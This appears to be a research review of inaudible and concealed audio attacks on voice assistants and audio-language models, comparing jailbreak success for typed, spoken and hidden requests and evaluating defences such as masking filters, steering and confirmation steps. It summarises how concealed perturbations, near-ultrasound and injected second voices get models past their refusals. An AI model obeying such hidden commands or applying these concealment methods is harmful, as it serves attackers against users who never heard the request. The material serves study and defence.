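To solve this problem, researchers would need to recruit younger people rather than more adults, measure each person's hearing in the relevant band and report results by age. A test at 70 dB may well be feasible, because researchers have already used levels of about 80 dB SPL with teenagers. Chance-level scores from ten teenagers who had each detected a slightly louder tone in the same band would be better evidence than the same scores from a hundred people in their fifties.

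## Does safety training hold against attacks listeners cannot detect?

A listening test can show that people don't detect an attack, but not why the assistant obeys it. If an assistant answers a harmful request delivered through a sound nobody heard, the same words might have worked just as well when typed, or its safety training might be weaker for speech than for text. The concealment itself got the request past the assistant's refusals only if neither explanation is true.

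Researchers can separate these explanations by delivering the same words in three ways: typed, spoken plainly, and hidden in a sound that listeners don't detect. If the success rates are T, S and U, then

U − T = (S − T) + (U − S)

The first bracket is the effect of switching from text to speech, and the second is the effect of hiding the speech. A high U alone is not enough to determine the size of either effect. Published studies usually report only one or two of the three rates, and often change the wording as well.

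### Typed and spoken requests

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without any jailbreak wording, harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time when typed and 6% when a synthetic voice read them, whether in a plain or a commanding tone. In a separate test with requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, plain speech succeeded 1.0% of the time against the voice version of GPT-4o and 4.3% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Feng and colleagues found a similar rate, 7.1%, for ten open models.

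Changing the wording had a far larger effect. Yu and colleagues took an existing text jailbreak that places the request inside a fictional story, and delivered it in several ways:

| Delivery of the story | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 44.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Neutral synthetic voice | 48.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Best of five speaking styles | 57.9% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

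Speech by itself made little difference to how often the attacks succeeded on GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o, the story raised the success rate of typed requests by about 39 percentage points, and neutral speech added only another four. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used the same requests or exactly the same model version. When people read 20 of the story prompts aloud, the success rate was 45% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for the typed versions, and 60% for Gemini, the same as when typed.

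The speaking style mattered more, although it had almost no effect without the story. The bottom row probably overstates the effect of style. The paper attributes those figures to an authoritative voice, but they match the highest of the five styles in its more detailed results, where the authoritative voice scored 53.7% on GPT-4o. The same results give 56% for Qwen2.5-Omni with a neutral voice, not 80%.

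Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, complied with spoken attacks less often than with text ones. Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks ended in real refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. A failed attack therefore doesn't always show that safety training held.

Other studies disagree about how well text jailbreaks carry over to speech. Luo and colleagues cite a large comparison in which audio attacks succeeded more often than text attacks. Chen and colleagues, in *AudioJailbreak*, found that published text jailbreaks had an average success rate of 42.7% on text models but only 9.1% when a synthetic voice read them to audio-language models. They attribute the gap to these models processing sound directly, without a transcript. The models may also lose track of long spoken prompts, as Qwen2.5-Omni seemed to.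 Switching to speech can evidently raise or lower the success rate, so researchers studying hidden attacks can't assume that the effect measured on one model holds for another.

Very low success rates are also hard to compare because the judge makes mistakes. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) reports an audio jailbreak of the open model Qwen2-Audio in which an automated judge counted 76.7% of 520 answers as successes. A person then checked 120 answers. The judge had wrongly flagged 2 of 21 safe ones, a false-positive rate a of 9.5%, and missed 13 of 99 unsafe ones, a false-negative rate b of 13.1%. The usual correction is

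true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

which raises the estimate to 87%. With the same judge, a model that never complied would still appear to comply about 10% of the time. Yu and colleagues used a different judge, whose error rates may be lower, but the gap between 5% and 6% is too small to interpret.

### When the words pass through a transcript

*Sirens' Whisper* combines a test of refusals with the strongest listening test among these studies. Its main measure is the non-refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. With near-ultrasonic delivery, the highest rates on commercial text models were 94% for Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Air and 78% for both DeepSeek and xAI's Grok-4. A stricter score, which also counts how specific and convincing the answers were, was 0.925, 0.745 and 0.740, respectively.

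These three models take only text, so the researchers put a speech recogniser in front of them. A model in this setup receives only the transcript, so if the transcript is the same, T, S and U must also be the same, apart from random variation between answers. In tests with background noise, the recogniser got only 2% to 4% of the words wrong, so Grok-4 received almost exactly the text that the attackers had written.

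The high rates are therefore mainly evidence that these models are vulnerable to the wording. Concealment keeps people in the room from intervening but poses no new challenge to the model's safety training.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. When the researchers removed the structured jailbreak wording but kept the hidden delivery, Grok-4's non-refusal rate fell from 78% to 17.8%. Removing either of two smaller components instead left the rate at 74% or 66%, depending on the component. The 17.8% rate is still higher than the rates for plain speech above, but those were for other models, and part of the jailbreak text remained in this experiment.

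The paper also compares its wording with four earlier jailbreak methods. On Grok-4, the non-refusal rate ranged from 2% to 82%, and an older method had the highest rate. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each were based on 50 requests. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the second-highest rate, 78%, runs from about 64% to 89%, so the four-point difference between the top two methods could easily be due to chance.

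The main results don't include the same prompts typed or spoken aloud. In a chain, both versions should score about the same as the hidden one. If the typed version scored much higher, the hidden delivery was losing words, and if it scored much lower, something other than the transcript was affecting the result.

### When the model processes the sound itself

An audio-language model can respond to features of a sound that a transcript leaves out, so concealing an attack could directly affect how well the model's safety training holds. *Sirens' Whisper* tested two such models, again with jailbreak wording. The non-refusal rate was 98% for GLM-4-Voice and 58% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

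Even when listeners cannot detect an attack, the model may not receive very unusual input. In a near-ultrasonic attack, people may hear nothing, but the microphone's recording contains fairly clear speech. The attack then tests the model's refusals in much the same way as saying the words aloud would, and the difference U − S may be small.

Other attacks work through the hidden change itself. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) typed harmful requests to SALMONN-7B, an open model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, and attached a recording that didn't contain the requests and was altered only to make the model answer what it would otherwise refuse.

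This design nearly isolates the effect of the sound. The researchers used 140 requests that the model had refused without the recording, so the success rate for the typed requests alone was zero by selection. Adding recordings with changes they describe as imperceptible raised it to as much as 55%. The model could still answer simple reasoning questions, so the sound hadn't just broken it. The concealed versions also left the recogniser's transcript of the recording correct, so a reviewer reading the transcript would have seen nothing wrong.

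The 55%, however, is the best result from a large set of experiments. The three concealment methods averaged 14%, 15.4% and 17.7%. Random noise succeeded 8% of the time, perhaps partly because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. On average, the designed sounds succeeded about 6 to 10 percentage points more often than random noise.

Gupta and colleagues also found that stricter concealment did not generally make the attack less effective. If that held for other models, an attacker could conceal the changes with little loss of effectiveness. However, the evidence that people couldn't hear the changes is weak. For one method, it rests on a cap on the change to each sample, and the researchers state that noise below this cap can't be heard. Another method adds a short burst of noise that the researchers describe as perceptible.

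SALMONN-7B is also an easy target. It is built on Vicuna, a text model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, and has no separate filter for harmful input or output. The researchers had full access to its internals. Playing the altered audio through a speaker and recording it again reduced the attack's success more than any other degradation they tried. The study is good evidence that a small change in sound can defeat a model's refusals, but weaker evidence that this would work on a current commercial assistant in a home.

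*AudioJailbreak* tested harmful requests on a wider range of models. Given full access to eight open audio-language models, the attack succeeded at least 46% of the time on each. Disguising the harmful request didn't consistently reduce success. On one model, the rate was 84% when the request was openly audible, 94% when it was hidden behind environmental sounds, 88% behind music and 68% behind harmless speech.

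Thirty English speakers recruited online listened to clips and chose whether each contained no instruction, a harmless one, a harmful one or an unclear one. They judged 83% of the undisguised attacks to be harmful, but reported no instruction in 90% of the attacks that used environmental sounds or music. They could hear the disguised clips clearly, so the result supports calling those clips unsuspicious but not inaudible.

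Harmful requests never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose internals the researchers couldn't see. For that test, they used the undisguised version of the attack, which they had crafted on other models. A method tailored to GPT-4o-Audio might do better.

In a second attack on GPT-4o-Audio, a third party adds a sound after the user's harmless question to make the model answer with a fixed rude phrase. This attack had success rates of 13% to 34%, with an attempt counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely covers this situation. The figures point to a risk of interference with ordinary users, but they don't measure how often the model answers harmful requests.

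### Quiet speech, measured on people and a model

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) varied the volume of a hidden voice and measured its effect on people and a model. They added speech suggesting a wrong answer to the soundtracks of videos, then asked Qwen2.5-Omni multiple-choice questions about them. Sixteen people watched other videos with speech added at the same settings and reported whether they thought a voice had been added and how much of it they understood.

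| Added speech | Noticed a voice | Understood at least some words | Understood every word | Model chose the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | – | 18.3% |
| Quietest level reported | 22.7% | 13.6% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 6 dB louder | 34.8% | 8.7% | – | 25.1% |
| 14 dB louder | 69.6% | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 20 dB louder | 95.7% | 91.3% | – | – |
| 32 dB louder | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

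At the quietest level, the voice went unnoticed in 77.3% of ratings, yet the model chose the suggested answer 3.6 percentage points more often than when the speech was muted. This amounts to about 50 extra answers out of 1,385, too many to attribute to chance. The paper's introduction reports a larger rise, to 25.1%, for speech that most people missed. That figure comes from the second-quietest level, where the voice went unnoticed in 65.2% of ratings.

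These results don't show that the model responds to speech that people can't hear, because the people and the model were given different videos. Nobody knows whether listeners would have missed the voice in the clips that steered the model. The same voice stands out more over a quiet soundtrack than over a loud one, so all 50 extra answers could have come from the minority of videos in which the voice was easy to notice.

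As the speech got quieter, its effect on the model faded faster than people's ability to notice it. At the loudest level, the speech raised the share of suggested answers by 36.4 percentage points, and every listener reported it. At the quietest, the effect on the model was a tenth as large, but people still reported a voice in more than a fifth of ratings. Some of those reports may have been false alarms. Participants also rated unaltered videos, but the paper's text doesn't include how often they reported an added voice in them.

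The evidence is stronger for unintelligible speech. When the voice was 14 dB above the quietest level, the model chose the suggested answer 14 points more often than with the speech muted, although listeners understood every word in only 4.3% of ratings. Most listeners noticed something, and they reported at least some words in about a third of the ratings, so someone listening carefully would probably notice the attack.

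The percentages from human raters are also imprecise. They are consistent with 22 or 23 ratings at each level, and five positive ratings out of 22 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 45%. Repeated ratings from the same person make the true uncertainty larger.

This study comes closest to the full three-way comparison, but it tests the model's answers, not its refusals. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the suggested answer 76.9% of the time when it was typed into the prompt, 60.6% when it was spoken at an easily audible volume, and 21.9% when it was spoken at the quietest level in the table. On these figures, hiding the speech made it much less effective, though part of the last drop may be because the quiet run used a different voice and covered only the first half of each video.

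Google's newer models also followed audible spoken suggestions, which raised the share of suggested answers from 9.5% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 10.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Typed suggestions raised it further, to 53.8% and 46.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, followed spoken suggestions more often than typed ones. None of these questions asked for anything harmful, so even perfect safety training might not have improved the results.

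### Commands that a model has no reason to refuse

The same limitation applies to most tests of audio prompt injection. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, eleven models processed a user's speech while a second voice or signal gave them a different command. The two kinds of attack that the paper classes as inaudible succeeded 82% and 71% of the time on average, while the eight audible kinds succeeded 6% to 76% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro preview was the most vulnerable, with an average success rate of 69% across all ten kinds, compared with 50% for GPT-4o's audio version.

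Most of these are commands an assistant would carry out for its own user, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would refuse a harmful request. None of the ten methods uses an ordinary voice speaking over the user at normal volume, so the study also doesn't measure the effect of concealment.

A low attack success rate could again reflect a weak model rather than a safe one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, at 27%, but it also completed only 42% of users' own commands when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro preview.

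The main results come from simulations, so they don't establish what people in a room would have heard. To test this, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 from their own laboratory, all of whom had passed a hearing screening. The volunteers gave a voice command to a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, without knowing when or how an attack would occur. Inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers seldom noticed them. This tests noticing better than comparing clips does, but it again included no teenagers.

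Users might still notice the effects of an attack. In the simulations, the models completed users' own requests 76% of the time without an attack but only 25% during one. A person who asks for a weather forecast and doesn't get it has a reason to look at the screen.

Chen and colleagues also reported high success for AudioHijack, but that work too concerned injected commands. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which very low-frequency sound reduces the accuracy of models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, among others. The researchers simulated what the target's microphone would receive and separately played prerecorded mixtures to people through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers. Such equipment often reproduces very low frequencies weakly, so people may have missed a sound they would hear from a real source in the room.

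### Which models have public evidence?

Few models have been through both a refusal test and a suitable listening test.

| Study | Did it test refusals? | Evidence about listeners | Commercial systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sirens' Whisper* | Yes | 32 people tried to tell the attack from background sound | GLM-4-Air, DeepSeek and Grok-4 behind a recogniser; Qwen-Omni-Turbo |
| *AudioJailbreak* | Yes, in one of two attacks | 30 people judged intent, not audibility | GPT-4o-Audio |
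| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Limits on the size or form of the change | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | None needed, because every attack was audible | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Chen and Ghadiyaram | No | 16 people reported whether they noticed a voice | Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro, with audible speech only |
| *Piggybacking on Perception* | No | 20 people used a phone during attacks | Gemini 3 Pro preview, GPT-4o's audio version, Doubao phone |

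Qwen-Omni-Turbo is the only commercial audio-language model in the table with both a refusal test and direct evidence that people couldn't detect the attack, and even that result depends on jailbreak wording. The newer Gemini models have public results for injected commands or misleading speech, but these studies don't show whether the models would refuse a harmful request that nobody heard. None of the refusal tests include ChatGPT's voice model, GPT-Live.

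These studies strongly suggest that jailbreak wording makes a commercial model more likely to answer a request, and that the wording can still work when the request is hidden from people. They give little reason to think that hiding a request makes the model more likely to answer it. Gupta and colleagues' results are the main reason not to dismiss that possibility, because they changed the sound but not the typed request.

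Developers are best placed to make the missing comparison because they can test their models before release and inspect the internals. They could publish it in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card would need separate refusal rates for the same requests typed, spoken plainly and hidden, each with and without jailbreak wording, rather than one overall rate for audio. The hidden sounds would have to be ones that listeners had failed to detect.

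The test would also need more requests than many attack papers use. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in plain speech and 10% of the time when the speech is hidden. With separate sets of requests, researchers would need about 435 for each type of delivery to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving the model the same requests in every form could reduce that number. With only 50 requests per type, researchers could easily miss a doubling, or mistake a few chance successes for an effect of the hidden sound.

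## Can an assistant be limited to what people can hear?

An attacker can use a masking model to work out where to hide a sound. A defender can use the same model to delete whatever it predicts that people can't hear before the assistant processes the recording. A successful attack would then have to be audible, which would give people nearby a chance to stop it.

### Dompteur

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tried to limit Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, to what people can hear. They assumed that no defence can limit how much an attacker changes a recording, because the attacker can always replace it with a plain spoken command. They therefore tried to limit the kind of change, so that any successful attack would be easy to hear.

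Their first step is a masking filter. It splits a recording into short frames and compares the level S(n, k) in frame n at frequency k with the hearing threshold H(n, k) from the MPEG-1 model:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

Multiplying the recording by the mask M silences every component at or below the limit, which is the predicted hearing threshold plus a margin of Φ decibels. At 0 dB, the filter removes only what the model predicts to be inaudible. At 12 dB, it also removes components up to 12 dB above the threshold. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech contains little that a recogniser needs.

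The last step is to retrain the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, because the unmodified recogniser had apparently been relying partly on sounds that people can't hear. When the researchers gave it filtered speech, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. After retraining, the rate on filtered speech was only 6.10%. With the frequency range cut but no masking filter, it was 5.55%, slightly below the original 5.90%.

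The researchers then attacked 50 recordings, assuming an attacker who knew every detail of the defence and could add as much noise as necessary. The last column gives the strength of the speech relative to the perturbation in successful attacks, and a negative value means the perturbation was stronger.

| Recogniser | Word errors on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Speech relative to perturbation |
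|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, with the attack hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

With no margin, the filter worked as intended but provided little protection. Every attack succeeded, with perturbations about 5 dB stronger relative to the speech than those hidden by masking. The large improvement came from also removing sound that people can hear. At the 12 dB margin that Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend against a fully informed attacker, the recogniser made a quarter more errors than the unmodified one, or about one extra wrong word in every 70.

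The paper's main result is that Dompteur forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure is the difference between the 8.7 and −15.6 dB in the table, so it is based on only two successful attacks against the defended system. No attacks succeeded at 14 dB, but by the calculation used earlier for listeners, up to 6% of similar attacks might still succeed, and the researchers acknowledge that other recordings might work.

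The researchers recruited 355 people online to test whether listeners could hear the attacks that remained. Participants rated the sound quality of six versions of each recording from 0 to 100: the clean original, an attack on the unmodified recogniser, three attacks on Dompteur with different margins, and a deliberately noisy version. The recordings included speech, music and birdsong. The researchers chose those in which the attack on the strongest version of Dompteur was cleanest, which should have favoured the attacker.

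Which version of a recording people heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in ratings, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the attacks on Dompteur were clearly noticeable. The percentage somewhat overstates the evidence because it includes the clean and deliberately noisy versions, which nearly anyone could tell apart. The test measured sound quality, so it shows that the attacks were audible but not that a listener would understand the command or become suspicious. The researchers say a better defence would force attackers to change the recording so much that people would hear the command itself.

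### Masking defences for newer models

Dompteur dates from a time when speech recognisers were separate systems. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that most acoustic defences had been tested on speech recognition, speaker verification or privacy tasks, so their value for audio-language agents is less certain. They also warn that cleaning up the input may remove cues that audio-language models need. Limiting the input to a frequency range chosen for speech could make it harder to identify a bird or a piece of music. Retraining a large audio-language model would also cost far more than retraining Kaldi.

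Chen and colleagues leave masking-based hiding out of their comparison with AudioHijack because, citing Dompteur, they say simple filtering easily removes such perturbations. This is true only of attacks designed without the filter in mind. The 2018 masking attack never succeeded against Dompteur, but an attacker who knew about the filter succeeded on all 50 recordings when the filter had no margin.

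The closest recent test is by Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*. They defend a model similar to Moshi, an open speech-to-speech model that listens and talks at the same time. They train the model to ignore sounds below the masking threshold instead of filtering them out. During training, they add noise whose spectrum follows the threshold and more noise in the model's internal representation of sound, and reward the model for responding as it would have without the noise.

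They then attacked the model with full knowledge of its internals and the defence, keeping every perturbation at or below the MPEG-1 threshold. Jailbreaks succeeded 76.2% of the time without the defence and 9.1% with it. The success rate of attacks meant to force a particular response fell from 91.7% to 8.3%, but only to 14.9% when the masking-shaped noise was left out. With the full defence, an automatic score of the model's speech quality dropped by 2.3% and training took about 1.4 times as long, but the finished model ran at its usual speed.

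These figures are much better than Dompteur's at the same threshold, although the systems and attacks are too different for a direct comparison. The study didn't test whether people could hear the attacks, so "below the threshold" means below the hearing threshold that the MPEG-1 model predicts. It also included no attacks above that threshold. A successful attack on the defended model might therefore have to be loud, or might need to be only slightly louder than the ones tested.

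Shamsaie and Modarressi also built a slower version with a mathematical guarantee that small enough changes can't alter the model's decision. They estimate that the guarantee extends only to perturbations 26 dB below the masking threshold, which have about 1/400 of the power the threshold allows. The guarantee covers none of the attacks they demonstrated.

Simpler processing has had mixed results. Sadasivan and colleagues stopped almost all of their attacks on an audio-language model by passing the audio through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound. Noise reduction failed at every setting but the strongest. At that setting, attacks delivered as digital files still worked 70% of the time, though ones recorded through the air didn't. The attacks hadn't been designed to evade these defences, and Wang and colleagues report that newer attacks can survive lossy compression.

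### Sound that changes inside the microphone

All these defences work on the recording, and by then a command that arrived as near-ultrasound can no longer be filtered out. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) explains that a microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, so the output can contain frequencies that were absent from the air. Some of these fall within the range of ordinary speech.

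By the time a digital filter receives the signal, the command is in the speech range and loud enough for people to hear if someone replayed the recording. A masking filter would therefore classify it as audible and keep it, and removing everything above 7,000 Hz wouldn't remove it either. The filter has no information about what people in the room heard, so it can only compare the recording with a model of hearing.

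The surest remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to inaudibly high frequencies. *DolphinAttack* (2017) identifies microphones' sensitivity above 20 kHz as the root cause, and reports that the iPhone 6 Plus's microphone resisted inaudible commands well. A microphone that blocked only sound above 20 kHz would still pick up near-ultrasound, which starts at about 16 kHz. Blocking that too should have little effect on speech recognition, since many recognisers use nothing above 8 kHz, but it could degrade music recorded on the same phone.

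New microphones don't protect devices that people already own. In *EarArray*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone can eliminate these attacks without changing the hardware. One possible change is to add a physical filter over the microphone. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes a filter made from acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape determines which frequencies they block. Traditional designs need more than 13 units to cover the range of attack frequencies, which makes a device less portable. Filters meant to stop audible attacks as well can interfere with genuine commands.

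Users can also reduce their exposure. A researcher quoted in the news report *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant* recommends headphones, because their sound is too faint to reach the microphone. This helps against hostile sound that would play through the user's own loudspeaker, but not through somebody else's.

Software can sometimes detect these commands even though it can't filter them out. Ultrasound fades with distance faster than audible sound, so Zhang and colleagues' detector compares the signals from several microphones on the same device. According to Wang and colleagues, *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looks for traces that the injected signal leaves in the recording. Liu, Lin and colleagues report an average area under the curve (AUC) of 98% across recorders, smartphones, tablets and other sensors. AUC is the chance that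 a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless recording, so 50% is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues caution that such detectors depend on the device and the type of attack, and may not recognise unfamiliar attacks.

### Looking for tampering in the file

AudioHijack leaves no such traces, because the attacker alters a digital file. Its perturbations also resemble echo, which people can hear, so a filter that removed only inaudible sound might well leave them intact. Chen and colleagues tested several other defences against it, mostly on the open model Voxtral-Mini.

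| Defence | Result against AudioHijack |
|---|---|
| Distort the recording slightly and compare the model's outputs | AUC below 0.6 for all four kinds of distortion |
| Hide part of the audio from the model and compare its outputs | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Warn the model about injected instructions | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings |
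| Check which parts of the input the model attends to | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

The first row shows the results for signal-level detection, which are close to guessing. The test may underestimate the method, which other researchers designed for speech recognisers. The original version compares transcripts before and after the distortion. Because an audio-language model may produce an answer instead of a transcript, Chen and colleagues had to compare the model's internal scores for possible next words. They consider those scores too unstable for reliable detection.

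Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make a detector impractical. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, the self-check in the fourth row would raise about 40 false alarms per 1,000 recordings, and only about one alarm in 140 would be genuine.

The last method was much more accurate, but it needs access to the model's internals. When Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the check, it caught only 69% of attacks.

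### Strengthening refusals instead

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests doesn't have to detect whether anyone heard them. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to strengthen refusals without retraining. It is a form of activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes an answer.

They first run 100 harmful spoken requests through the model, with and without a written refusal attached. The average difference in the internal numbers gives a direction v that corresponds to refusing. Pushing every answer in that direction would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so they find the main directions U along which its responses to harmless requests vary, and remove those from v:

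v⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)v

The model then adds a small multiple α of the result to its internal numbers h at each layer:

h′ = h + αv⊥

On the open model Qwen2-Audio, the defence reduced the success rate of plainly spoken harmful requests from 51.6% to 10.8%. When the researchers added a small, deliberately designed perturbation to the audio, the rate was 24.4% without the defence and 6.0% with it.

The second result is weaker evidence about hidden attacks than it seems. The perturbation more than halved the success rate on the undefended model, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the speech becoming harder to understand. Random noise had almost the same effect, with rates of 27.2% and 7.2%. The test therefore shows that SARSteer still works on degraded speech, but it doesn't show that SARSteer withstands a perturbation that makes a model more likely to comply. The researchers also didn't check whether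 people could hear the change.

The benefit also varies widely between models. The balanced score in the table is the average of the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of similarly worded harmless requests not refused.

| Model | Harmful success, undefended | Harmful success, with SARSteer | Balanced score, undefended | Balanced score, with SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
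| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

On Voxtral-Mini and Qwen3-Omni, SARSteer prevented only a few harmful answers and slightly lowered the balanced score. A written warning reduced the success rate of harmful requests on Voxtral-Mini much further, to 2.4%, but made the model refuse 54% of harmless requests. With SARSteer, the model refused only 0.8% of harmless requests, and this low refusal rate is the method's main advantage on Voxtral-Mini.

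SARSteer changes a model's internal numbers, so a company that only rents access to someone else's model usually can't use it. Stronger refusals also can't stop most injected commands, because an assistant would carry out the same commands for its own user.

### Giving people another chance to notice

A person who didn't hear a command can still stop it if the assistant asks for confirmation first. It could carry out trivial requests at once, but check with the user before it sends money, unlocks a door or deletes files. It has to ask before acting because a detector's warning is of little use once the door is open. *SUAD* (2025), a defence against injected ultrasound, also aims to block hostile commands rather than only warn about them.

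Some defences for software agents automate this check. Wang and colleagues describe a "verify-before-commit" design, in which an agent can reason freely about its input but can't act until a separate step has compared the action with the user's intention. Other designs give the agent only the permissions its current task requires, or enforce fixed safety rules before a robot moves. These limits apply however the attack reached the system, so they don't depend on a model of human hearing.

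However, an automatic check relies on information about what the user wanted. If the assistant has mistaken a hidden command for the user's own, the check may approve it. Wang and colleagues found that existing controls rarely account for who spoke or to whom, and that many come from work on agents that process only text.

Asking the user to confirm avoids this problem, as long as the answer comes through something that sound can't operate, such as a button on a phone. But it makes the assistant less convenient, and convenience is why many people use voice. Someone who is driving or has wet hands can't easily press a button, and a blind user may not be able to read the question. People would probably also start approving frequent requests without reading them, so designers have to reserve requests for actions that could cause serious loss or be hard to undo.

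A visible record of what the assistant heard gives people a chance to notice an attack afterwards. It works best when a speech recogniser passes text to a language model, because the transcript is what the model received. The recogniser in *Sirens' Whisper* got nearly every word right, so a user who glanced at such a transcript would have seen the attacker's request.

Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that speech-to-speech models turn sound into spoken actions without a transcript that anyone can inspect. A developer could add a separate speech recogniser to produce one, but the transcript might look normal, as the transcripts of Gupta and colleagues' concealed attacks did.

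For these assistants, a list of actions is more dependable than a transcript, because it shows an unexpected payment however the model interpreted the sound. Keeping the audio too would let a reviewer hear commands that the microphone had shifted into the speech range, but it would also store the private conversations of everyone in the room, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded.
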